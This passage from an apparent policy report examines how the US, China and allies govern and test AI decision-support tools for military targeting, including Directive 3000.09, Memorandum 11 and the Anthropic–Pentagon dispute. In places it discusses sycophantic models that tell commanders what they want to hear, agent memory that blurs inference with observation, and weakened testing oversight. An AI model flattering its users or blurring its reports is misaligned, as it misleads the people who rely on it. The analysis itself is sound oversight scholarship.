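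China's leaders know about false reporting. Lim notes that the Central Military Commission warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results" in disciplinary regulations issued at the end of 2025. There is no public evidence that such reports have corrupted a PLA decision-support system, so the danger is an inference from how these systems use data and how frightened officers behave.

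PLA Daily often covers both flawed AI training data and data fabrication, but Lim found no article that linked pressure to misreport inside the PLA to the data its AI would depend on. Its articles warn that skewed training data could make a model direct fire at secondary targets, and that narrow data can produce a model with high test scores and little ability. The Chinese term for data fabrication appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Lim tried several combinations of search terms, but the matches concerned fraud in civilian statistics, tampering by an enemy or technical flaws in datasets.

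Lim suggests that the PLA's writers are silent either because they haven't noticed the connection or because they know they can't publish it, since it would blame Xi's own campaign for weakening the army's AI. Which explanation is true can't be determined from public sources. He argues that even if officers privately see the problem, they can't debate it or develop remedies in their own press.

Lim's search may also have missed some indirect criticism. Chinese military authors often phrase a complaint as a recommendation, so a call for "independent verification of training records" might be the criticism he was looking for, even though it contains none of his search terms. Officers could also discuss the problem in classified reports. The absence of such criticism from PLA Daily is good evidence that its editors won't print it, but much weaker evidence that nobody is working on the problem.

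### Conviction, control or a message abroad

PLA writers may insist on human command because they believe in it. This position dates back to at least 2018, when one PLA Daily article called the human the "leading factor" in war, and it is consistent with the technical doubts that CSET found in Chinese journals. It also appears in material for ordinary servicemen, such as *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024), which comes from a series that the newspaper People's Navy ran to help naval personnel understand intelligent warfare. Lim found that PLA Daily articles defended human command in operational terms well over 20 times as often as in terms of party control.

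Besides sincere belief, officers have a career motive for calling the commander irreplaceable, because the argument defends their standing against both algorithms and political interference. Kania's account also suggests that the belief may be conditional. She found the PLA more pragmatic than US and NATO militaries, looking for whatever combination of human and machine gave an advantage instead of treating traditional human control as an absolute requirement. If so, writers who object to AI because it is opaque or unoriginal might drop the objection once it wins enough wargames.

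Another possible explanation is that the Party can control a general through promotion, indoctrination and arrest, but cannot control a model in these ways. Software could also disrupt how the PLA divides authority. A report by Larry Wortzel, a former US military attaché in Beijing, found that political commissars share equal power with operational commanders and that AI weapons will worsen the resulting command problems, according to the Washington Times (2025).

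The 20-to-1 ratio seems to count against this explanation, but Lim warns against reading too much into it, because an argument in operational language can still serve the Party. A better objection is that the usual formula mentions the commander but not the commissar. If the purpose were to protect the Party's hold on decisions, more articles would presumably say that the party committee decides.

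The Party's wish for control could also lead it to embrace AI, since a leader who fears disloyal generals might prefer software that he can configure from Beijing. CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI* adds that the PLA's centralized decision-making may limit how well it can use decision support. Because a wish for control could explain either limiting AI or embracing it, the insistence on human commanders is weak evidence of that wish.

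China directs some of its message about human control abroad. In March 2026, a journalist asked the defence ministry about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted military use of US companies' AI. Its spokesman, Jiang Bin, replied that humans must keep primacy in military AI and control all relevant weapons, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He also criticized giving AI too much influence over decisions in war, according to a bilingual transcript of his remarks. The answer let China look more responsible than the United States and matched its diplomatic statements on human control.

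Foreign messaging is the weakest of the three explanations for the whole pattern. A government that wanted to reassure foreigners would have little need to tell its own soldiers the same thing in Chinese three times a week. The message may still be useful abroad in ways its writers didn't intend. Conviction and party control are both plausible, and the public record isn't enough to tell them apart, partly because an officer who believed in human command could write the same article as one who was protecting the Party.

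The timing of the articles might help explain why they reserve the decision for the commander. Lim offers his article-level counts on request, so researchers could compare them month by month with purges, diplomatic meetings and new AI models. Peaks before international negotiations would suggest that the message is meant for a foreign audience, while peaks during political campaigns would suggest that it serves party control. Comparing the articles with the PLA's English-language publications would show whether the message reaches foreigners more often than soldiers.

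Internal rules would be better evidence, because officers have to follow them. If the unpublished guidelines on joint operations require a commander to approve certain AI recommendations, the message that commanders make the decisions is more than publicity. Another test is whether the military tolerates some mistakes by officers who wrongly overrule the software in exercises, as it would have to if it believed in human judgment.

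The software's design may be the most revealing evidence of the PLA's motives, because the PLA has to pay for the features it wants. If it trusted the commander's judgment, it would ask vendors for tools that show alternatives, explain their uncertainty and make it easy to reject a recommendation. If it were mainly concerned with control, it would ask for a record of every time a commander departed from the advice, with a copy sent to his superiors or the commissar. Either design would formally leave the decision to the commander, but the second would give him a strong reason to agree with the software.

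## What US and allied rules require of the human who decides

PLA Daily insists that the commander decides, but China has published no rule on what deciding must involve. The United States has had a written standard for human judgment since 2012, but it covers weapons and not most of the software that recommends targets for a staff to consider.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing program, called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". The current text, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

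The Pentagon has deliberately left open what counts as "appropriate" human judgment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The primer adds that human judgment means broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon to search an area for six hours can therefore meet the standard without seeing any of the targets it attacks.

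There is a good case for this flexibility, because a crew facing a ballistic missile has seconds to decide, while a staff planning a strike may have days. A rule strict enough for the staff would stop the crew from firing in time. But nobody has defined how much judgment is enough, so an outsider can hardly ever show that a commander exercised too little.

The directive defines an *autonomous* weapon as one that needs no further intervention by an operator once activated. It is *operator-supervised* if the operator can still step in and stop it. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group means a particular formation of tanks, not a model of tank. On the coast road, a missile sent against six launchers that an officer has picked out is semi-autonomous, while one sent to destroy any launcher it finds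 there is autonomous.

The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when the directive came out, referred to intervention by a "human operator". The 2023 text drops the word "human", but its glossary defines an operator as a person.

Most autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval from senior officials. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps each engagement within the time and area the commander intends, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also require testing plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must verify that the weapon, its interface and its crew's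 training have met these standards in practice. If the algorithms, the mission or the expected targets change substantially, the process starts again.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks by striking objects such as incoming missiles. Patriot's auto-fire mode seems to fit the second exemption. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, though Congress now requires notice of any waiver.

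### Why the directive doesn't put a human in the loop

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This seems to conflict with the directive, which never uses the phrase "in the loop", defines a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, and explains how to get one approved. The Congressional Research Service also says that US policy doesn't prohibit such weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. Perhaps the official meant that a person always decides to switch the weapon on, which is true, but the weapon can then select and attack targets without further human involvement.

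The exclusion for decision support covers autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". This boundary is odd because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon lists the same jobs that decision-support AI does. Such a weapon may identify potential targets, cue them to the operator and prioritize selected targets, provided the operator keeps control over which ones to engage.

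The directive applies to the software that ranks the vehicles on the coast road if that software is part of a missile battery. The battery's designers must then make the interface readily understandable to a trained operator, show the system's status and use data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. If a separate program at headquarters produces the same ranking and an officer reads the coordinates to a pilot, the directive covers at most the guided bomb. None of these duties applies to the headquarters program, even though it may shape hundreds of strikes.

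The Pentagon's five AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020, apply more broadly, to AI capabilities in general. Under the first, personnel are to exercise appropriate judgment and care and remain responsible for how they use AI. That principle covers an officer reading an AI-ranked list. But it names no reviewer and requires no approval, so compliance depends on the officer and his superiors taking it seriously.

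### What the law of war covers instead

The law of war applies to the attack whatever the status of the software. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to call off the attack if they learn that it isn't. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's law-of-war manual also requires feasible precautions. The manual treats these precautions as duties that only people, not weapons, can have.

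*Feasible* means practicable in the circumstances, so the duty grows with the time and information available. Suppose the software labels a column of civilian fuel tankers as missile launchers and the commander bombs it. He probably failed in his duty if he had ten minutes and the drone video was on the next screen, but probably not if the vehicles seemed about to fire and he had no other source of information. Whether he met the duty depends on what he knew at the time, and an honest and reasonable mistake is generally not a war crime.

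A large part of the question is therefore whether it is reasonable to believe the software, and courts have not settled that. The more thoroughly a military has tested and certified a tool, the more easily an officer can defend trusting it. This is fair to the officer, but it also means that official approval can excuse him from the checking it was supposed to support, which is the "moral buffering" that Dobos and colleagues described.

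Command responsibility makes commanders liable for war crimes by their subordinates if the commanders knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Software is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime, so the doctrine doesn't apply to a simple machine error. It could apply if a targeting staff knowingly kept using a tool that repeatedly listed civilians as targets and the commander let them. Military discipline is more flexible, since a superior can relieve a commander for poor judgment without proving a crime.

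### Memorandum 11

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded and replaced the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25. The new memorandum binds the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and it covers AI in general, so it applies to decision support. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum also sets testing requirements.

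*Controllability* means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. For a weapon, that might mean switching it off in flight. If a system advises a headquarters that certain vehicles are launchers, the outcome to monitor is whether they were, which the headquarters may learn only after the strike, if at all. A staff that finds the error the next day and corrects the software has met the definition, which doesn't require anyone to check the advice before acting on it.

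*Steerability* is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues a given set of objectives. The definition does not specify who does the shaping. A model steered by the Pentagon could be one that keeps reporting contrary evidence even when a general does not want to hear it, while a model that is very steerable by its user might also be sycophantic.

The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals" who exercise authority to accomplish a lawful objective. That wording rules out software as a link in the chain, which agrees with PLA Daily. The memorandum's accountability clause makes commanders and agency heads responsible for "these obligations", meaning the ones just listed, which concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. Some readers have taken the text more broadly. Fudan University, in an analysis that cites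 Michael Horowitz, writes that the memorandum places responsibility for AI use in the military and intelligence chains of command. A commander who bombs the wrong building on bad advice would still be accountable under the older rules.

The memorandum mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that America's competitors show little regard for it. A classified annex, also due within 90 days, may be stricter.

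### The update that has not appeared

The memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. The new version is supposed to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command and operational authorities, and the Pentagon must review the directive every year. On July 24, Tan (2026) was still urging the department, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, to update its definitions but otherwise keep its approach.

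A search in early December 2026, three months after the deadline, found no public text of an update. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the update without releasing it. Congress should know which, because a 2023 law requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. Until a new text appears, outsiders can cite only the 2023 version.

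The Pentagon is also reorganizing around autonomous weapons. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reported in September that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted a twelfth combatant command devoted to them. By December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for the command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

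The order to rewrite the directive worried some Democrats. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Horowitz, whose aircraft experiment with Kahn appears earlier and who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he would like Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about using force.

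Congress has two drafts of its annual defense bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would have to allow supervision and intervention, have fail-safes for manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. NOTUS reports that the bill would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without such judgment, which would extend the requirement to decision support. However, the required features are all part of the system, and an officer could have them without using them.

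The House committee's draft would address the gap by directing the Pentagon to revise its policies, including the directive, to cover AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" on the use of force, according to the House Armed Services Committee's summary, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Examples include operational planning, developing targets and choosing weapons for them. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change." Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supported oversight but expected it would be hard to loosen the restrictions fast enough as the tools improve.

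The scope of the review would depend heavily on how "materially influence" is read. A broad reading would overwhelm reviewers with ordinary software, since even a weather forecast influences almost every air strike. Under a narrow reading, a vendor could argue that its tool is exempt because it merely informs an officer who decides independently. The drafts were not yet law on December 8, 2026, the date on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, saw important gaps in the protection of civilians even with the proposals before Congress that summer.

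### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the Pentagon clashed over human oversight with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's Pentagon contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January, Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, but Anthropic refused to give up the two exceptions.

Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI can infer from scattered data. Pentagon officials answered that the law and their own policies already dealt with these dangers. In their view, elected leaders and the officers under them decide how to fight, and no company should be able to veto a lawful operation, especially one already under way.

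Anthropic and the Pentagon each had a valid objection to the other's safeguard. A company's usage policy has no democratic mandate, and its executives can change it at any time. But the Pentagon's assurance rested partly on Directive 3000.09, which permits autonomous weapons and which the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic broke down, published contract language with the same weakness. The language barred OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so the Pentagon can change the limit by changing its policy.

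In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for speaking out. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate supply-chain order while it considered the case. As of that month, Anthropic could keep working with other agencies but could not get new Pentagon contracts.

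Memorandum 11 then applied the Pentagon's position to every supplier. Agencies must make sure that no company can block, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year. According to Fudan University, an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations suggested that the first clause responded directly to the Anthropic dispute. That clause covers a vendor's ability to interfere, so it might still allow a promise that exists only in the contract. It would not allow the vendor to enforce that promise by cutting off service, and it might not allow a model trained to refuse certain orders.

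The dispute had little to do with decision support. Anthropic's exceptions left the military free to use Claude for intelligence analysis and planning, and NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped with 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US war with Iran. Early in that war, US forces hit an Iranian girls' school that they had labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Requiring a person to approve each strike, which is roughly what Anthropic wanted for weapons, would not by itself have corrected the label.

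### Allied wording

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Either real-time supervision or limits set in advance can count as involvement, so the policy, like the US standard, doesn't require a human in the loop for every attack. The main difference is that the British policy calls for involvement rather than judgment, and a commander can be involved in a strike without having judged much. Neither "appropriate" in the US standard nor "context-appropriate" in the British one specifies how much is required.

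The same British policy also sets out principles that cover all military AI, which are more useful for decision support. One requires clear human responsibility for AI-enabled systems, with defined means of human control throughout the systems' lives. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence backed the principles with an internal directive, JSP 936, under which each part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for AI. Somebody must therefore answer for the use of a planning tool, whether or not it is connected to a weapon.

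NATO's defence ministers agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. They resemble the Pentagon's five, with some identical wording, and add lawfulness. They cover all AI applications and call for appropriate judgment and care and for clear human responsibility. Each member applies them to its own forces, so their effect depends on national rules such as Britain's.

Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in 2025 for developing equipment that contains AI. Officials first sort projects by risk, based on whether the AI's output affects the use of destructive force, and then examine the riskier ones for legality, human involvement and clear responsibility. A tool that nominates targets could fall in the riskier group if the ministry develops it as equipment, but office software that a staff later uses for planning probably would not.

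A 2019 Australian paper on autonomous weapons sets out the country's approach, a "system of control" that runs from design and training, through rules of engagement and targeting procedures, to review after combat. Control therefore does not depend on a single approval. Although the paper is about weapons, the idea suits decision support well, because a label can be wrong long before anyone is asked to approve a strike.

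| Rule | What it asks for | Does it reach decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force | Only inside a weapon system |
| US Memorandum 11 (2026) | Steerable, controllable AI that respects the chain of command | Yes, but it requires no human check before a strike |
| British policy (2022) and JSP 936 (2024) | Context-appropriate involvement in weapons, and clear responsibility for all AI | Yes |
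| NATO principles (2021) | Judgment, care and clear human responsibility | Yes, as far as each member applies them |
| Japanese guidelines (2025) | Human involvement and responsibility, checked during development | Partly |
| Australian system of control (2019) | Human control at every stage from design to review | Indirectly, through targeting procedures |

The US and allied rules that apply to AI decision support mostly set out who is responsible. More detailed requirements for how a person should be able to judge appear mainly in rules about weapons.

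### Approving a ranked list

Suppose software screens 2,000 vehicles along the coast and gives the commander a list of 40 probable launchers, ranked from most to least likely. He has an hour to review the list and spends four minutes on each of the first ten, which leaves 40 seconds for each of the other 30. He rejects four and approves 36.

A human selected every target on the final list, so the missiles that hit them are semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. The commander exercised judgment and kept final authority, and his four rejections show that he didn't approve targets automatically. But he never saw the 1,960 vehicles that the software left out, and the ranking determined whether a target got four minutes of review or 40 seconds. If the software left out every launcher with camouflage netting, his review could not have found them. The list also didn't include the option of watching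 the road for another day.

Commanders can reply, with some justification, that they have always relied on their staffs to select what they see. No general reads every intercept. Intelligence officers decide what to show him, planners bring him three of the dozens of options they considered, and the law has never required him to redo their work. Staffs, like language models, can be opaque, and they have long told generals what they want to hear. If a commander may rely on a captain's list, it seems arbitrary to forbid him to rely on a better one from a machine.

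This shows that a commander need not see everything, but not that relying on software is the same as relying on a staff. Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that ordinary planning involves many people with different expertise, which builds in checks and balances, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI reached its decision. An air-defence specialist may object to a plan that an intelligence officer likes. The commander can ask the captain why a vehicle is on the list, learn something from how she answers, and discipline her if she was careless. Her mistakes also stay in one headquarters, while the same software can make the same mistake in all of them at the same time.

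Some of these checks could survive if the staff keeps working alongside the software. Three officers are still a staff in Clark's sense if each builds a list from their own sources and then compares it with the machine's, but not if they only format the machine's list. The two arrangements would look the same on an organization chart and under most of the rules in the table.

A rule that dealt with the list itself would need different requirements, such as having the software show a sample of what it left out or having an officer search part of the road without it. The record-keeping in the Senate draft and the auditability in the House draft would at least let an investigator work out afterwards why a target was ranked first, but they would be less help to a commander with 40 seconds to decide.

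## How systems are tested before commanders rely on them

A commander who has 40 seconds for each target can't investigate the software that picked it. He depends on people who examined the software earlier, preferably in conditions like his own. A military can use test and evaluation, the trials and analysis that show whether a system works well enough to field, to find out how often its software confuses fuel tankers with missile launchers before anyone fires at a target it picked.

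In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) divide the case for trusting a system into a claim about what it must do, evidence of what testers saw it do, and an argument that connects the two. For example, if software labeled 95% of vehicles correctly in July, that result is evidence. The claim that it will do as well on a wet road in January needs an argument that the July result still applies. After reviewing 240 documented testing practices, Richard and colleagues concluded that this argument is the weakest of the three parts for the newest AI systems. A test of such a system can meet every procedural requirement and still predict its behavior in the field poorly.

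### What the tests have to measure

Testing the model alone is the easiest part. Testers run it on labeled images that were not in its training data and count its mistakes. The test images must also differ enough from the training images. If a drone films the coast road for an afternoon and engineers train the model on half the frames and test it on the other half, almost every test image will be nearly identical to a training image, and the score will be too high. Plans are harder to score than labels because a staff carries out only one of them and never learns how the others would have turned out.

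Testers play the enemy and try to fool the model with netting, decoys, fake signals or corrupted training data. An average score is misleading because a real enemy will repeat whatever works. If nine kinds of camouflage fail and the tenth hides a launcher every time, the enemy will use the tenth. Passing also shows only that the model can handle the tricks the testers thought of.

Testers also have to measure how well officers perform with the model's help and repeat their tests after an update, because a new version can be better on average but worse at the job a particular headquarters needs.

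| Share of vehicles labeled correctly | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight images | 90% | 97% |
| Night images | 80% | 60% |
| Test set with 80% daylight images | 88% | 90% |
| Headquarters that works with 80% night images | 82% | 67% |

A vendor who reported only the test-set score could truthfully call the update an improvement. But the headquarters would now get wrong labels for a third of its vehicles instead of less than a fifth, and its staff would still have the habits they formed with the old version. Engineers guard against this with regression testing, which means rerunning the old tests on the new version. Here, the regression test would reveal the problem only if the engineers scored day and night separately.

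### Why people and software are hard to test together

The value of human review depends on the errors it catches, so testers need to measure how many errors real officers catch when they are tired and busy. These officers are scarce, and a trial takes them away from other work. They also know that the system is being tested, which probably makes them check it more carefully than they would three weeks into a war. Results from one staff may not apply to another, or to the same staff after half its members have changed posts.

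Counting approvals is much easier than planting errors in an exercise, but it doesn't show whether officers are checking the system's recommendations. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes routine. A headquarters that approves 98% of recommendations may have excellent software or inattentive officers. Richard and colleagues therefore want militaries to record each rejection and the reason for it. This would help, although in the field nobody knows at the time which rejections were right. In an exercise with planted errors, the instructors do know, because they chose which recommendations would be wrong.

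The choice of cases can also bias the test. Research cited by Richard and colleagues found that more automation improves routine performance but leaves people worse at recovering when the automation fails. A trial with only routine cases would therefore favor the most automated design without testing how well people recover when it fails.

The hardest problem is that officers can calibrate their trust only if they know how well the software performs. If an officer has learned to doubt it at night and an update fixes its night vision, his caution, once justified, will lead him to rely on it too little. Richard and colleagues identify human supervision as a problem for testers but don't assess the methods for testing it. They explain that such testing requires experiments on people, which their set of testing practices did not include, and that testers must first establish how stable the software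 is.

### Systems that change without an update

In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, choosing for itself which sources to search and which tools to use. In its announcement, the Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight. Richard and colleagues use the project to introduce the problem, but they reviewed published methods and did not test Agent Network.

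Many agents keep a memory of earlier work, so their behavior can change while the software stays the same. Suppose an agent maintains the picture of the coast road from one watch to the next. On Monday it infers that a barn hides a launcher. By Thursday the inference is in its memory alongside real sightings, and the new watch officer can't tell them apart. Nobody has changed the software, so nothing prompts a new test. The engineers could freeze the memory to keep the old test results valid, but the headquarters wants the agent because it carries information from one watch to the next.

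Agents' outputs also vary from run to run, since each step depends on the one before. Two staffs could give the same planning agent the same problem and get different plans, even if neither made a mistake. Testing each agent separately doesn't solve this. One agent might produce a sound supply plan and another a sound strike plan, but the combined plan fails if the first assumes that the troops move on Tuesday and the second assumes Thursday. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effect was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

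They conclude that testers can't support a broad claim such as "this system is safe for command", but could support narrower ones as methods mature, such as "this tool may rank vehicles on one stretch of coast in daylight". They also recommend that test evidence have an expiry condition and that someone be responsible for the remaining risk. The military would then have to keep reviewing its decision to field the system.

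### The January 2026 strategy

By contrast, in the AI strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, Hegseth tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment. AI researchers use the word for getting a model to pursue the goals that people intend, so he may mean that the forces should tolerate models that sometimes misbehave. He could also mean agreement between departments, since the rest of that paragraph in the memorandum is about cycle times and adoption rates. The second meaning is less alarming, but either would justify less checking before a system is fielded.

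Under the strategy, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office must arrange with vendors to have the latest models ready for use within 30 days of public release, and the department must make this a primary criterion when it buys models. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive requirements that don't come from statute. It can't waive the independent oversight of major weapon programs, which Congress has written into law. But a language model that helps a staff write plans is unlikely to count as a major weapon program, and many of the rules that apply to it are department policy, which the board can waive.

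Hegseth also calls for eliminating "blockers" to a list of activities that includes data sharing, hiring, and test and evaluation. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he sees testing as one of the things that inhibit fielding, although read literally, eliminating "blockers" to testing could mean removing whatever slows testers down.

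The department's metrics may matter more than the strategy's wording. Project leaders must report how fast they deploy, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and on its "mission impact". Mission impact could include mistakes, but the strategy doesn't require anyone to count them. It also requires benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. Hegseth is concerned there about ideological tuning, but a model that agrees with whatever a general believes isn't objective either, so the benchmarks could also test for sycophancy.

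### The arguments over speed

Delays in testing a better model can lead to more wrong decisions, because commanders keep using the older one in the meantime. The deferential commander from the earlier example catches a fifth of the machine's errors. If a new model is right 90% of the time instead of 80%, he and the machine together choose correctly 87.5% of the time instead of 80%. During the wait, he therefore gets about 75 more decisions wrong per thousand than he would with the new model.

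Field use also produces evidence that laboratory tests cannot, which matters to a military that has never fought the war it is preparing for. The strategy calls for operators' feedback "within days not years". Many approval procedures also suit ships better than software. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* criticises Britain for this, because it has no separate route for buying AI and so applies assumptions meant for hardware. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy can be out of date six months after officials write it.

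The calculation above assumes the new model is better at the commander's own task. That has to be tested, and the 30-day target leaves little time to do it. If a trial with a real staff takes six weeks and a new version arrives every month, the staff will always be using a version nobody has tested with people.

Under Hegseth's strategy, failures are also supposed to speed up learning, but people can learn from a failure only if they notice it. A program crash is obvious, but staff may never find out that a target list left out camouflaged launchers. If the list mistakenly includes a school, updating the software afterward can't undo the strike.

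The case for speed is strong for tasks like drafting letters, where errors do little harm and are easy to see, but weak for choosing targets, where errors can be deadly or hidden. The strategy sets the same 30-day goal for both. An office could still meet it sensibly by releasing a new model for paperwork at once and waiting until trials are over to use it for target lists.

A clear testing standard could make approval faster. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which proposes a way for the Pentagon to combine speed with rigor, attributes the slow adoption of many AI tools partly to uncertainty about how to test and assure them. An official who doesn't know how much evidence is enough may keep asking for more, which delays approval.

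### The testing clauses of Memorandum 11

The White House memorandum of June 5, issued five months after the strategy, requires all national security agencies to carry out "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing and evaluation, on the AI they adopt. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance even "outside intended operating conditions", which is a demanding standard for a model trained only on data from deserts. A Pentagon board presumably can't waive the testing requirement, because it comes from the president.

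However, the memorandum doesn't reverse the strategy. It also directs agencies to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". And the testing it requires covers only qualities of the system, including confidentiality, availability and reliability. An agency could test all of these without having an officer use the system.

The details depend on standard testing methods. The Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to submit them. It isn't clear whether they did. Under the memorandum, two White House officials review the methods, which are to be published only "where appropriate", so the lack of a public text wouldn't show that the agencies missed the deadline. The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes a test range for national security AI, if Congress provides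 the money.

### Who does the testing in the United States

The Pentagon's independent Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

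The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results a year later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office's authorized civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. The team that assesses cyber security had nine of its original ten posts by then, but the team for land and expeditionary warfare had five of its 19. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, although GAO says several factors contributed to this.

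According to GAO's summary, the reorganization streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a risk that troops will receive equipment with "undocumented shortfalls". Oversight may be weakest for systems that the Pentagon wants quickly. In fiscal 2024, the office received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of programs on a fast-track purchasing route, but by February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

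CBS News reported in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* that the Pentagon had also terminated all the work the Institute for Defense Analyses did for the office. The institute manages the repository that holds the office's digital test data, and GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own repository. Old test data are especially valuable for AI because engineers need them to check whether an update has made a model worse.

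GAO's audit shows that the office best placed to give an independent opinion has fewer people to do so. The audit was about weapons, so it isn't evidence that anyone has fielded a bad decision-support tool. Outsiders also depend on the office to publish its findings. In an August letter responding to the audit, Senator Warren's office (2026) pointed out that the law requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version of any classified report.

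The Pentagon's inspector general has examined AI more directly but published less. On June 29, 2026, the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) announced a check on recommendations still open from five earlier reports. One, from November 2024, evaluated how well the Chief Digital and AI Office governs and buys AI. Another, from February 2026, examined how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was integrating Maven. That report would be the most useful for judging decision support, but it is classified. The announcement contains no findings and establishes only that some of the inspector general's recommendations were still open while the Pentagon was speeding up its adoption of AI.

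According to NOTUS, the Senate's draft defense bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety testing.

### Britain's named duties

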